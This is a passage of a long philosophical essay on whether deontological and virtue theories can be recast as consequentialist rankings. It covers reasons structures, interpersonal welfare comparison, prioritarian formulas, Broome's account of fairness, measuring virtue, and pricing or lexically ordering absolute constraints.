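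Economists face a similar problem when they compare health programmes by cost-effectiveness. In 1996 Christopher Murray discussed how to construct the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of population health used in these comparisons. He proposed adjusting it for ethical values only if there was something like a consensus behind them. He cited much evidence that most people care how health is distributed, but he found the evidence conflicting and left distribution out. Because the unadjusted total was the default, disagreement about how to adjust it favoured keeping it.

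None of this refutes Dreier by itself. Roman and Arabic numerals name the same numbers, even though long division is much harder in Roman numerals. The doctor's case is more awkward for him, because the ranking loses a distinction that her theory makes. He could reply that the distinction isn't part of the theory's verdicts, since the theory judges both acts wrong, but this helps only if verdicts are all that matters.

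### The order of explanation

Most moral philosophers also want to know why acts are wrong. E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 argued that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise. The consequentialist counterpart implies the reverse, that breaking a promise is wrong because the outcome ranks lower.

Portmore thinks that deontologists have the order of explanation backwards. On his view, reasons for doing something come from reasons for preferring its outcome, so Abe ought to keep his promise because he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it.

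A neutral test is hard to find. Suppose Abe breaks a promise to meet a friend because he has to pull a child out of a pond. Breaking the promise isn't wrong, but it still seems slightly bad, which might suggest that its badness doesn't depend on wrongness. But Ross could say that Abe still has a prima facie duty to his friend, and that this duty explains why breaking the promise is bad.

Stephen Emet and Christopher Howard object instead to how consequentialists explain the verdicts. In Howard's example, the mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. If it would be wrong to kill her, the natural explanation is that she has a kind of value that rules out treating her as a mere means. Howard argues that a consequentialist has to say that you ought to prefer to keep your own hands clean, which sounds self-indulgent.

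Portmore's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that the preference can itself depend on the victim's value:

1. The sixth stranger is an end in herself, so you owe her respect.
2. Because you owe her respect, you ought to prefer not to kill her as a means, even to save the five.
3. So the outcome in which you don't kill her ranks higher for you.
4. So it is wrong to kill her.

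Howard argues that your reasons have their source in the victim's value, and so don't derive from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. This doesn't follow, because your reasons could come from the victim's value by way of reasons for preferring some outcomes, just as tap water comes from a reservoir through a pipe.

A consequentialist can therefore include the victim's value in the explanation. It is less clear why the explanation needs to mention preferences, since owing the victim respect already seems to be a reason not to kill her. The five are also ends in themselves, so respect favours not killing her only if it concerns how you treat people more than what happens to them. In that case, respect seems to apply directly to the act.

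Frances Kamm's view raises a related difficulty because, as Schroeder explains, Kamm bases constraints on inviolability, the status of a creature that nobody may permissibly violate. You can affect whether someone violates the sixth stranger, but not whether the stranger is inviolable. A ranking that counts violations as bad therefore doesn't capture what Kamm thinks is important. Portmore could perhaps use inviolability to explain why you owe the stranger respect, but he would still have to show that the preference adds anything.

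One might also object that an explanation that starts with respect for persons is really Kantian. Consequentializers reply by distinguishing what makes an act right from the deeper rationale for it. A believer might think that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills us to maximise happiness because he is perfectly good. Her rationale is utilitarian, but she thinks God's will makes acts right. If she came to believe that God was not good and wanted people to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that doing so was right, whereas a utilitarian who came to believe the same thing about God would still think it wrong.

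This reply also counts against Dreier. The believer and the utilitarian reach the same verdicts as long as the believer thinks God is good, but they would disagree if she stopped thinking so. This is true even if God couldn't possibly be bad, in which case their theories match in every possible world. By contrast, nobody could learn anything about water that would be a reason to think it boils at 100 °C but not at 212 °F.

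### Raising one arm or both

Dreier's view also requires that "has the highest-ranked outcome" can't come apart from "ought to be done". The philosopher Frank Jackson has an example in which they seem to. You know for certain what would happen in each of these cases:

| Left arm | Right arm | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Wonderful things |
| Up | Down | Dreadful things |
| Down | Up | OK things |
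| Down | Down | OK things |

You are free to raise either arm or both, but you know that if you raise your left arm, you won't raise your right. Should you raise your left arm?

Philosophers called actualists say you should not raise your left arm, because dreadful things would happen if you did and OK things would happen if you didn't. Possibilists say you should raise both arms, since you can and it would be wonderful. You can't raise both without raising the left, so they conclude that you should raise the left.

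The two sides rank all the outcomes the same way. They disagree about whether you should do something that would turn out badly on its own but is part of the best thing you could do. If "ought to be done" just meant "has the highest-ranked outcome", they would have nothing to disagree about.

Dreier could say that the possibilist must rank these outcomes differently after all. Shyam Nair objects that this would uncharitably attribute a very implausible ranking to one side. Here, the possibilist would have to rank the dreadful outcomes above the OK ones.

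Dreier might do better to apply his claim only to complete options, which here are the four rows of the table. Both sides can agree that raising both arms has the best outcome and that you ought to do it. But he would still need a rule for acts that are only part of an option, such as raising the left arm, and the ranking doesn't provide one.

### Which properties matter, and how

If theories with the same verdicts can differ, we need a way to write down the difference. Dietrich and List do this by representing a theory as a "reasons structure", which has two parts:

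- The normative relevance function $N$ specifies the set $N(K)$ of properties that matter in each context $K$. A context includes the menu, and it can also include who is choosing.
- The weighing relation $\trianglerighteq$ compares sets of properties. If $S \trianglerighteq S'$, the properties in $S$ weigh at least as much as those in $S'$.

Write $P(x,K)$ for all the properties that option $x$ has in context $K$. The ones that matter are those that are also in $N(K)$:

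$$N(x,K) = P(x,K) \cap N(K)$$

An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every option on the menu $[K]$:

$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for all } y \in [K]\}$$

This resembles the earlier formula for choosing from a ranking, but it compares the options' properties instead of the options themselves. For a utilitarian, the relevant properties are amounts of total welfare. In Mara's case, a total of 12 outweighs totals of 11 and 8, so only A is permissible. A bare ranking also puts A first, but it doesn't specify what makes A better.

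Different reasons structures can give the same verdicts. Dietrich and List's example is ethical egoism, the view that people should do whatever is best for themselves. Suppose option X gives Ann 5 units of welfare and Bob 1, while Y gives Ann 3 and Bob 4. On one version of egoism, only Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses, and only Bob's matters when Bob chooses. On another, the only thing that ever matters is the chooser's own welfare. Either way, Ann should choose X and Bob should choose Y.

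Dietrich and List classify the version that names Ann and Bob as consequentialist, because it uses only properties an option has no matter who is choosing. They classify the version about the chooser's own welfare as non-consequentialist, because whether X gives the chooser 5 units depends on who the chooser is. So on their definitions, egoism's verdicts don't determine whether it is consequentialist.

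Dreier might well say that this kind of difference doesn't matter. The Kantian copy of utilitarianism is a more convincing example. Its only relevant property is treating humanity as an end, and an option with this property outweighs any option without it. If acts have the property exactly when they maximise welfare, the Kantian also permits only A. But she gives a different reason for choosing A, and nothing in her theory ranks B above C, because both fail to treat humanity as an end. The utilitarian thinks B is better than C, although both are wrong.

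The method works only if we restrict what counts as a relevant property. Dietrich and List show that if "being option $x$ in context $K$" counts as one, a reasons structure can reproduce any set of verdicts. It would then explain no more than scoring right options 1 and wrong options 0.

We can learn something about a theory's reasons from its verdicts if we restrict the list of properties we consider. For example, we can't explain why a polite guest avoids the biggest piece of cake if we consider only properties that each piece has regardless of the others. But we can't tell from verdicts alone that different things matter in different contexts. Dietrich and List prove that if some reasons structure gives a set of verdicts, another gives the same verdicts with the same properties mattering in every context, although whether an option has these properties may depend on the context.

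### The comparison with science

Philosophers of science call a theory underdetermined when the evidence fits a rival equally well. W. V. Quine discussed the possibility of two scientific theories that predict all the same observations but explain them differently. Dietrich and List think something similar happens in ethics, with verdicts in place of observations. Instrumentalists, who think the main point of a scientific theory is to fit the observations, usually think the choice between such rivals matters little. Realists think at most one is true. Dreier's position resembles instrumentalism, and Dietrich and List argue that anyone who thinks reasons are important should reject it.

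Marius Baumann also treats consequentializing as a source of underdetermination, along with translations in the other direction. In *Going Algorithmic*, he assumes that a moral theory has to explain what makes acts right as well as sort them into right and wrong. A consequentialist theory and its deontological copy sort acts identically but give incompatible explanations. On this view they are different theories, and we can't choose between them by looking at more cases.

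Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, applies the same idea to Derek Parfit, who argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism largely agree about what people should do. Parfit compared them to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. Baumann presents Parfit's argument as a defence of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, against the worry that people disagree too much for there to be any. But if the three theories still have incompatible explanations, Parfit has at most removed the disagreement about what people should do, and someone who doubts that there are moral truths could still point to the disagreement about why they should do it.

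Some philosophers of science have tried to show that evidence underdetermines every theory by giving a recipe for making rivals. For example, we could take any theory in physics and say that a demon produces exactly the observations it predicts. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann compares consequentializing and deontologizing to such recipes. The demon isn't much of a threat to physics, because our only reason to believe in it is that it fits the observations. A moral theory made only by copying another theory's verdicts has the same weakness, unless its explanation of those verdicts has independent support.

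Unlike scientists, moral philosophers often revise their verdicts to fit their explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that Portmore calls the Coherentist Procedure, in which a consequentialist adjusts her judgements about which outcomes people ought to prefer and which acts are right until the two fit together. If a verdict requires a preference that she finds absurd, she may give up the verdict. A deontologist who started with the same verdicts has no such reason to change her mind, so the two theories may then disagree about what to do.

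## What changes when welfare, fairness or virtue is treated as a quantity?

Most of the scores discussed so far only had to rank the options correctly. Maximising total welfare is more demanding because it requires amounts of welfare that we can compare between people. Fairness and virtue raise similar problems, and it is less obvious what we would be measuring.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

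In Mara's choice, the two people's welfare was 10 and 2 under A, 6 and 5 under B, and 4 and 4 under C, so A had the highest sum. Suppose we now record the second person's welfare in units a third of the size. That person's life doesn't change, just as a room doesn't get longer when we measure it in feet instead of yards. But their figures become 6, 15 and 12, so the sums become 16, 21 and 16, and B now has the highest.

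This is why the sum needs a common unit. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, suggested treating principles for judging social welfare as making certain information "inadmissible". To make this precise, we list the changes to the figures that we think reflect no real change in anyone's life, then reject any rule whose ranking depends on such a change.

| Change to the figures | Highest sum | Best for the worse-off person |
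|---|---|---|
| None | A | B |
| Add 100 to all the second person's figures | A | A |
| Take the square root of every figure | B | B |
| Multiply the second person's figures by 3 | B | A and B tie |
| Multiply the second person's figures by 4 | B | A |

Adding 100 to one person's figures changes who seems better off, but not how much anyone gains or loses by moving from one option to another. The ranking by sum depends only on those gains and losses, so A still wins. Taking square roots preserves comparisons of levels but not of gains and losses. Multiplying one person's figures by 4 changes both kinds of comparison, and the two rules swap winners.

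A view about how welfare can be measured can exclude a moral theory. We can't maximise the sum of welfare unless we can compare people's gains and losses, even if we can compare their levels of welfare. Giving priority to the worse-off does require comparing levels, because we need to know who is worse off and can't work that out from gains and losses alone.

Many economists in the 1940s thought that neither comparison meant anything. Kenneth Arrow, who was one of them, proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of conditions that look reasonable. Sen (1999) explains in his Nobel lecture that comparing different people's levels of welfare helps, even without units, while measuring each person's welfare in units doesn't help if we still can't compare people. Mara's case suggests why. The first person prefers A to B and the second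 prefers B to A, so their preferences alone are evenly balanced. We have to compare the two people to see that the second person under A is worse off than anybody under B. Blackorby and Bossert also argue that using richer information of this kind is the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result.

Comparisons of welfare between people don't have to be exact. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) noted that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which people's welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. His later lecture gives an example that falls between them. We can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without knowing how to convert one person's units of welfare into another's.

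We can apply this to Mara's choice. Let $k$ be the value of one of the second person's units, measured in the first person's units. The totals are then

$$A: 10 + 2k \qquad B: 6 + 5k \qquad C: 4 + 4k$$

B beats C for any positive $k$, because both people are better off under B. A beats B only if $k$ is less than 4/3. Knowing that $k$ is between 0.5 and 1.25 is therefore enough to show that A has the highest total. If we know only that $k$ is between 1 and 2, we can rule out C but can't choose between A and B. This is another way a ranking can be incomplete, even for a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare.

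*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) illustrates a stranger limitation of the usual mathematics with two options for a society of two people. One gives them 40 and 70 units of welfare, and the other gives them 50 each. Suppose we prefer the higher total unless somebody falls below a threshold, say 30 units, in which case we give priority to the worse-off. We then choose the unequal option, because its total is 110 rather than 100.

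Now suppose everyone's welfare under both options falls by half. The figures are 20 and 35 against 25 and 25, so we switch to the equal option. If we also halve the size of the unit, the figures return to 40 and 70 against 50 and 50, although both people are still badly off. In the standard framework, a rule uses only the figures, so it must select the unequal option again.

A moral view that includes a poverty line isn't irrational. The standard framework excludes such views only because it records welfare numbers without their scale. Morreau and Weymark include the scale, so a rule can treat a real loss of welfare differently from a change of unit.

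### A formula for caring about distribution

Even with a common unit, adding up welfare ignores how people share it. A total of 12 counts for the same whether two people have 6 each or one has all 12. A well-known family of formulas adds up a transformed version of each person's welfare instead:

$$W_e = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i^{\,1-e}}{1-e}$$

Here $u_i$ is the welfare of person $i$, and $e$ is a number, zero or higher, that sets how much priority the worse-off receive. When $e$ is 1 the formula would divide by zero, so we add up the natural logarithms of people's welfare instead. The economist Anthony Atkinson used formulas of this kind in 1970 to measure inequality.

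| $e$ | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Order | Weight of a small gain at 2, compared with one at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 | 8 | A, B, C | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9.15 | 9.37 | 8 | B, A, C | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 2.77 | B, A, C | 5 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.37 | −0.50 | B, C, A | 25 |

With $e = 0$ this is the utilitarian sum. B overtakes A when $e$ is about 0.34, and C overtakes A at about 1.35. By the last row, the order is the same as if only the worse-off person counted.

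The last column shows why. A small gain to someone at level $u$ adds $u^{-e}$ times the gain to the score, so a gain at level 2 counts $5^e$ times as much as the same gain at level 10. With $e = 10$, it counts nearly ten million times as much. As $e$ grows, the formula therefore approaches the rule that puts the worst-off person first.

Somebody has to choose $e$, which is difficult. Mara should choose A if $e$ is 0.3 and B if it is 0.4, but few people's sense of fairness is precise enough to distinguish those numbers. One could choose $e$ by deciding how many units a person at 10 should give up so that a person at 2 can gain one, but that is the original moral question, and the formula only applies the answer consistently.

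Morreau and Weymark note that, for most values of $e$, this family also needs comparable ratios of welfare. Doubling every figure doesn't affect the order, but adding 10 to every figure puts A ahead again when $e = 0.5$, with a score of 15.87 against 15.75 for B. Zero therefore has to mean something definite, such as a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If anyone's welfare falls below zero, the formula with $e = 0.5$ requires the square root of a negative number.

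The case where $e = 1$ is unusual because it doesn't need a common unit of welfare, although it still needs a meaningful zero for each person. Adding logarithms gives the same order as multiplying the welfare figures, and here the products are 20, 30 and 16. If we multiply the second person's figures by 3, each product triples and the order stays the same.

The formula seems to measure how good a distribution is when gains to the worse-off count for more. That may well be a better thing to maximise than fairness, but it isn't obviously the same thing. C is the only option under which the two people are equally well off, yet no value of $e$ ranks it first, because both people do better under B. Someone who thinks fairness is equality could agree that Mara should choose B and still call C fairer.

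### Fairness as a response to claims

John Broome proposed a different account in his article "Fairness" (1990). He thinks fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty we owe to the person herself. If treating Ann would be good publicity for a hospital, the hospital has a reason to treat her, but the publicity gives her no claim.

Suppose the hospital has 12 doses of a painkiller, and that Ann and Ben both have claims to it. Write $x$ for the number of doses a person gets and $s$ for the strength of the person's claim. The division is fair when

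$$\frac{x_{\text{Ann}}}{s_{\text{Ann}}} = \frac{x_{\text{Ben}}}{s_{\text{Ben}}}$$

If their claims are equally strong, they should get 6 doses each. If Ann's claim is twice as strong, perhaps because the hospital injured her, she should get 8 and Ben should get 4. The same division into 8 and 4 is therefore fair in one case and unfair in the other, even if the doses do them as much good in both. A formula that uses only welfare figures must give both cases the same score. On Broome's account, then, fairness isn't a property of a distribution of welfare, so no choice of $e$ could make such a formula measure it.

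On Broome's account, if Ann and Ben have equal claims to the medicine and the hospital pours it all down the sink, it treats them with perfect fairness. Broome accepts this, and *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that fairness is perfectly achieved even if everyone gets nothing. If we ought to give the medicine to somebody, the reason must be something other than fairness.

Broome doesn't think people should simply maximise fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but that you should save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

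Other philosophers think fairness depends on whether people get what they are due, as well as on how they do compared with others. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* also distinguishes the amount of a claim from its strength. If a bankrupt firm has £60 left and owes £100 to one person and £50 to another, dividing the money in proportion to the amounts gives them £40 and £20. But if the smaller debt is unpaid wages and the larger one is a bonus, we might think the wage claim is stronger. A theory that uses only amounts, as Curtis's does, can't take account of this.

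We could still score fairness by working out $x/s$ for each person and deducting points according to how far these ratios are from their average. An unfair division would then score below zero, and a fair one would score zero. Pouring the medicine away would also score zero, so we would need to add a term for the good the medicine does and decide how much weight to give fairness relative to that good.

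We would also need meaningful ratios between the strengths of claims. If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Ben's, she should get 8 doses, but if it is only one and a half times as strong, she should get 7.2. It is fairly easy to believe that one claim is stronger than another, but much harder to see what would settle whether it is twice or one and a half times as strong. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin 2016) explains that, for a good that can't be divided, Broome recommends a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims. Setting those weights requires the same information about ratios.

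### Whose virtue, and when?

Virtue has a complication that welfare doesn't. Before we can maximise it, we need to decide whose virtue counts, and over what period.

Dan, a head chef, could cruelly humiliate a new waiter tonight. In one version of the case, this would shame three other cooks out of doing the same to other people. In another, the restaurant would suspend him for it, which would prevent him from being just as cruel on two occasions next week. Suppose that every humiliation is equally bad and that nothing else is at stake.

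| What Dan tries to achieve | If it would prevent three cruel acts by others | If it would prevent two later cruel acts of his own |
|---|---|---|
| As much virtue in the world as possible | Be cruel | Be cruel |
| As much virtue as possible over his own life | Refuse | Be cruel |
| As much virtue as possible in this act | Refuse | Refuse |

The last two rows resemble the agent-relative and time-relative rankings of Abe's promises. Most virtue ethicists would presumably want Dan to refuse in both versions, and only the last of the three aims implies that he should.

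The case is more complicated than the table suggests, because cruelty depends partly on motive. If Dan hated what he was doing and did it only to protect other people, we might call it harsh or wrong without calling it cruel. The table applies only if the plan requires him to be really cruel. He would then have to make himself enjoy the waiter's distress to reduce the amount of such enjoyment in the world. Some people will doubt that anyone could do this on purpose, but he could at least let himself dwell on how much the waiter annoys him.

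### Promoting a value and honouring it

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes the difference between these aims as one between promoting a value and honouring it. You promote a value by bringing about as much of it as possible, no matter whose it is, and you honour it by exhibiting it in your own conduct, even if there is less of it overall as a result.

Pettit uses pacifism as his example in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000). He contrasts the Quakers, who refuse to be violent themselves, with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted there to be less violence. Both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second, because someone who wants to minimise violence may have to support a war to prevent a worse one.

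Honouring a value can mean exhibiting it over one's whole life or at every moment. Pettit mainly discusses the whole-life version, but notes that a stricter view would require people to exhibit the value at every moment, even if they exhibited it less over their lives as a whole. These two versions are the last two rows of Dan's table, and promoting virtue is the first row.

Pettit also argues that honouring a value has a drawback. Suppose Dan thinks it would be right for him to refuse to be cruel. What is right for him is right for anyone in the same position, so he must think that they should all refuse. Pettit adds that judging an act to be right gives you a reason to prefer that it happens, so Dan has a reason to prefer that everyone in his position refuses. But if his being cruel would put several others off cruelty, that may be the best way to satisfy this preference. It is then hard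 to see why he should still refuse, unless he thinks his own conduct is special just because it is his.

Pettit's proposed solution is that "right" works like "prudent". I can agree that an investment is prudent for you without having any reason to want you to make it. He thinks this is a substantial drawback for people who aren't consequentialists, though not necessarily a decisive one.

The problem seems smaller if Dan has another reason for wanting the other cooks to behave well. He may want it because he cares about the people they would humiliate, not because refraining would be right. But he cares about those people for the same reason that he cares about the waiter, so he still needs to explain why three of them don't outweigh the one waiter. He could say that he owes it to the waiter not to be cruel, whatever he should do to protect the others. Pettit's argument at least shows that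 a plain wish for people to act rightly doesn't support honouring a value over promoting it.

In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (2024), Pettit points out that honouring respect is equivalent to promoting the agent's own showing of respect. If so, Dan maximises something in every row of the table, but what he maximises differs from row to row. Pettit still wouldn't call every row consequentialist, because he uses that word only for theories that give everyone the same aim.

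Pettit assumes that people can promote whatever they can honour in their own lives, but he came to doubt that they can honour everything they can promote. It is easy enough to promote the survival of uninhabited wilderness, for instance, but much harder to say what exhibiting it in your own life would involve.

### Virtue by degrees

All three of Dan's aims assume that there can be more or less virtue. The philosopher Thomas Hurka gave an account of this in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). He starts with simpler goods, such as pleasure and knowledge, and simpler evils, such as pain. Virtue consists in good attitudes to these things. Loving a good for its own sake or hating an evil is a further good, while loving an evil or hating a good is a further evil. On this account, compassion is a virtue because a compassionate person minds someone's pain, and cruelty is a vice because a cruel person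 enjoys it.

People can care about things more or less strongly. On Hurka's account, how much they care should also be proportional to how good or bad those things are. If the waiter's humiliation is twice as bad as a ruined dinner, Dan should mind it twice as much. So to measure Dan's virtue precisely, we need to measure both how much he cares about things and how good or bad they are. Any problem we have in comparing these quantities is also a problem for measuring virtue.

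Hurka also holds that an attitude is always less good or bad than the thing it is about. Suppose the humiliation is an evil of 10, Dan's enjoyment of it is an evil of 4, and a colleague's sympathy is a good of 3. The total is −10 − 4 + 3 = −11. With one sympathetic colleague, then, the sympathy does not outweigh the humiliation, which is the right result because it would be absurd to humiliate waiters to give people opportunities for sympathy.

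But with five such colleagues the total is −10 − 4 + 15 = 1, and the humiliation seems to have made the world slightly better, even though each person's sympathy is still a smaller good than the humiliation is an evil. This happens because the sympathy is added up across people. Anyone who wants to total the virtue in the world therefore needs another rule to prevent it, such as a limit on how much good all the sympathy for a single evil can add up to.

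### Can anyone write the formula?

John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that we can't codify what virtue requires. However carefully someone wrote down her idea of kindness as a set of rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong to her. A kind person doesn't need the rules because she is sensitive to what each situation requires, in something like the way people see things.

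McDowell argues that we shouldn't assume consistent reasoning requires a guiding formula, so people who can't state their rule may not just be guessing. He draws on an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Even someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, because she would also have to apply any formula we gave her.

He also thinks virtue can silence other considerations instead of outweighing them. If an honest person finds a wallet, the fact that she could keep the money doesn't count for her as a reason at all, not even a small one that loses to a bigger one. This is hard to capture with a sum that has fixed weights, but not with Dietrich and List's representation, in which a property can matter in one context and not in another.

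Even if McDowell is right, it can still be possible to maximise virtue. As long as a virtuous person always finds at least one of the available options permissible, we can score the permissible options 1 and the rest 0, even if nobody can state her verdicts more briefly than by listing them all. McDowell's claim implies only that nobody can write a finite rule that gives the scores in new cases.

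His evidence, that every code of kindness so far has had exceptions, also has more than one possible explanation. Virtue may have no code, or the right code may be long and nobody has found it yet. It is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish these possibilities, except perhaps a code that works.

### Acting for the right reasons

Paul Hurley's argument that consequentialism can't absorb Aristotelian or Kantian ethics depends on verdicts that the usual method of consequentializing leaves out. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, he borrows Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. A decent customer also pays, because she owes the money. If we ask only whether there were good reasons to pay, both did the right thing.

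Aristotle thought that a person can do what a just person would do without acting justly. To act justly, she must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and do it from a firm and settled character. Similarly, Kant thought that a shopkeeper who charges honest prices only out of self-interest acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. Hurley takes these to be central verdicts about acts.

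Hurley then presents consequentializers with a dilemma. If they leave motives out of the outcomes, they give the gangster and the decent customer the same score and so miss an Aristotelian verdict. If they include motives, the best outcome is the one in which somebody does the right act for the right reasons. They can then match the verdicts, but only because they have put the whole of Aristotle's theory into the ranking. Hurley thinks the result isn't a substantive version of consequentialism.

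An obvious objection is that the gangster's motives make him a bad person without making his act any worse. Hurley replies by comparing actions to beliefs. A lucky guess and a piece of knowledge can both be true, but we evaluate them differently because of the reasons behind them. A person's reasons also affect what they do next. The gangster might steal the money to pay for his coffee, walk out if he learns that the security camera is broken, or keep the extra coins if he gets too much change.

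The best reply is probably to include motives and give an independent reason for ranking them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialists may rank outcomes by anything except whether the acts that produce them are right or wrong. So they can rank the decent customer's payment higher, but only for some reason other than its being right.

In Pettit's example, someone helps you move into a new flat. An opportunist who wants a favour gives you only the help, whereas a friend would also have helped when it was inconvenient or you were in a bad mood, so you can rely on him. Pettit argues that this reliability is a real consequence of acting from friendship, and that people have good reason to care about it. He says much the same about honesty, respect and justice. *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review of his 2015 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds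 that his approach gives consequentialists a way to capture value that seemed to belong only to virtue ethicists and Kantians.

An option may not be able to include a motive. Dan's options might include "help" but not "help out of friendship", since people can't usually choose their feelings. Pettit replies that you can choose what to pay attention to, so if you treat your friend's needs as reasons to help, and act on them, you have in effect chosen to help as a friend.

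Pettit's reason makes the ranking substantive, but it might not match Kant's verdicts exactly. If competition were so fierce that the self-interested shopkeeper would never dare cheat anyone, his customers could rely on him completely. It is hard to see what they would lose, but Kant would still say that he doesn't act from duty. Pettit also wants people to promote respect and friendship generally, which could require Dan to be cruel to one waiter if that made other people kinder. An agent-relative ranking would avoid this second problem, though Pettit wouldn't call the resulting theory consequentialist.

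A consequentialist who wants to match Kant's verdicts perfectly could say that acting from duty makes an outcome better in itself. Hurley would answer that this only restates Kant. But he also says that a Kantian and a consequentialist who value all the same things can still disagree, because only the consequentialist thinks a ranking of outcomes captures everything about how those values bear on action. If that is a real disagreement, the consequentialist's theory isn't just Kant's in other words, and the second half of Hurley's dilemma looks weaker than the first. His stronger point is that the consequentialist needs an argument for her side, which matching Kant's verdicts doesn't provide.

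### What each quantity needs

| What people maximise | What they must be able to compare | What they must also decide |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Gains and losses between people | Whose welfare counts |
| Welfare of the worst-off | Levels between people | Whose welfare counts |
| The sum with $e$ above 0 | For most values of $e$, ratios of welfare between people | How large $e$ should be |
| Fairness, on Broome's account | Strengths of claims | Who has a claim, and how much fairness matters beside other goods |
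| Virtue, on Hurka's account | Strengths of attitudes and the value of their objects | Whose virtue counts, and over what period |

The questions in the middle column are mostly about measurement, and their answers could rule out some theories but not others. If nobody could compare one person's gains with another's losses, utilitarians would have nothing to maximise, but people who put the worst-off first could still apply their theory. No discovery about measurement would settle the questions in the right-hand column. Two people could agree on every fact about Dan's character and still disagree about whether he should protect his own record or reduce cruelty elsewhere.

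Virtue needs the least measurement when the aim concerns only the present act. If Dan can either humiliate the waiter or leave him alone, he only needs to rank leaving him alone higher. He would need finer comparisons if all his options were somewhat unkind. He would need Hurka's units, or something like them, if he had to weigh a certainty of a small unkindness against a one in ten chance of a great cruelty.

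## Can absolute duties survive numbers and risk?

Dan would have less to measure if he had an absolute duty not to be cruel. A duty is absolute if it applies however good the results of breaking it would be. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) gives as examples Kant's view that people must always keep their promises and the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to punish someone for a crime you know he didn't commit. If Anscombe is right, we don't have to work out how bad such a punishment is, because no benefit could justify it.

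A duty like this is harder to apply when you don't know which options would break it. A court can be nearly but not completely sure that a defendant is guilty. So an absolutist has to decide what to do about small chances of breaking a duty, which is difficult with or without a formula.

### Constraints and prices

In 1974, Robert Nozick distinguished two ways in which rights could matter. They could set a goal, which is to have as few violations of rights as possible, or they could be side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. In one of his examples, a mob enraged by a crime will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless someone punishes a man he knows to be innocent. He should punish the man if the goal is to minimise violations, because one violation would prevent many, but he mustn't if rights are side constraints. This is the contrast between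 promoting and honouring a value, applied to rights.

We can try to imitate a side constraint by charging the agent a price, $\lambda$, for each violation she commits herself:

$$\text{score} = \text{benefit} - \lambda \times \text{violations}$$

Suppose an agent can produce 10 units of benefit without violating anyone's rights, or 15 units by committing one violation. Any penalty above 5 units for the violation makes her choose the 10 units, just as a ban would. If the violation would produce 100 units instead, the penalty has to be above 90 to have the same effect.

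The penalty for a violation must be greater than the most good any violation could do if it is to work in every set of options. If benefits always lie between 0 and 1,000, any penalty above 1,000 will do. But if there is no limit to how much good a violation might do, every finite penalty will be too small in some set of options. How much this matters depends on how absolute the constraint is meant to be. Huemer notes that even Nozick nearly takes back his absolutism in a footnote. Someone who would punish an innocent man to save a billion people might accept a very large finite penalty.

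Economists often replace limits with prices, using a method named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Suppose a builder may make noise for at most 3 hours a night, and $x$ hours of noisy work produce $10x - x^2$ units of benefit. Without the limit she would do the most good by working for 5 hours. Now remove the limit and charge her $\lambda$ for each hour:

$$10x - x^2 - \lambda x$$

This is highest when $x = (10 - \lambda)/2$, so setting $\lambda = 4$ makes her stop after exactly 3 hours. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ also measures how much she would gain per extra hour if we relaxed the limit slightly.

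If the work becomes twice as valuable, the price has to rise to 8, because at the old price she would work for 4 hours and exceed the 3-hour limit. But if we charged her 8 for the original work, she would stop after 1 hour, although she was allowed 3. So this price can be too high as well as too low. A price that enforces an outright ban cannot be too high, because the number of violations cannot fall below zero.

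These prices, like other scores built from verdicts, reproduce a constraint without explaining it. The builder's neighbours may think she should stop after 3 hours because they need to sleep, and that continuing would wrong them even if she could easily afford the charge.

### When one thing always comes first

We can avoid deciding how much benefit would justify a violation by giving the duty lexical priority, as Dreier suggested for broken promises. We then compare benefits only between options with equal violations. Dictionaries order words in the same way, since the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. In Martin Smith's example from *How to Model Lexical Priority*, if lives have lexical priority over headaches, you should cause any number of mild headaches rather than kill one innocent person.

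Consequentialists can give things lexical priority too. On the standard reading, Mill thought intellectual pleasures were better than any quantity of merely sensory ones. Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

A lexical order is complete and transitive, but we can't always represent it by a single real-valued score, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose each outcome has a level of security for people's rights, $r$, and a level of welfare, $w$. Both can be any real number, and security has lexical priority. Now suppose that some score $u(r,w)$ matches this order.

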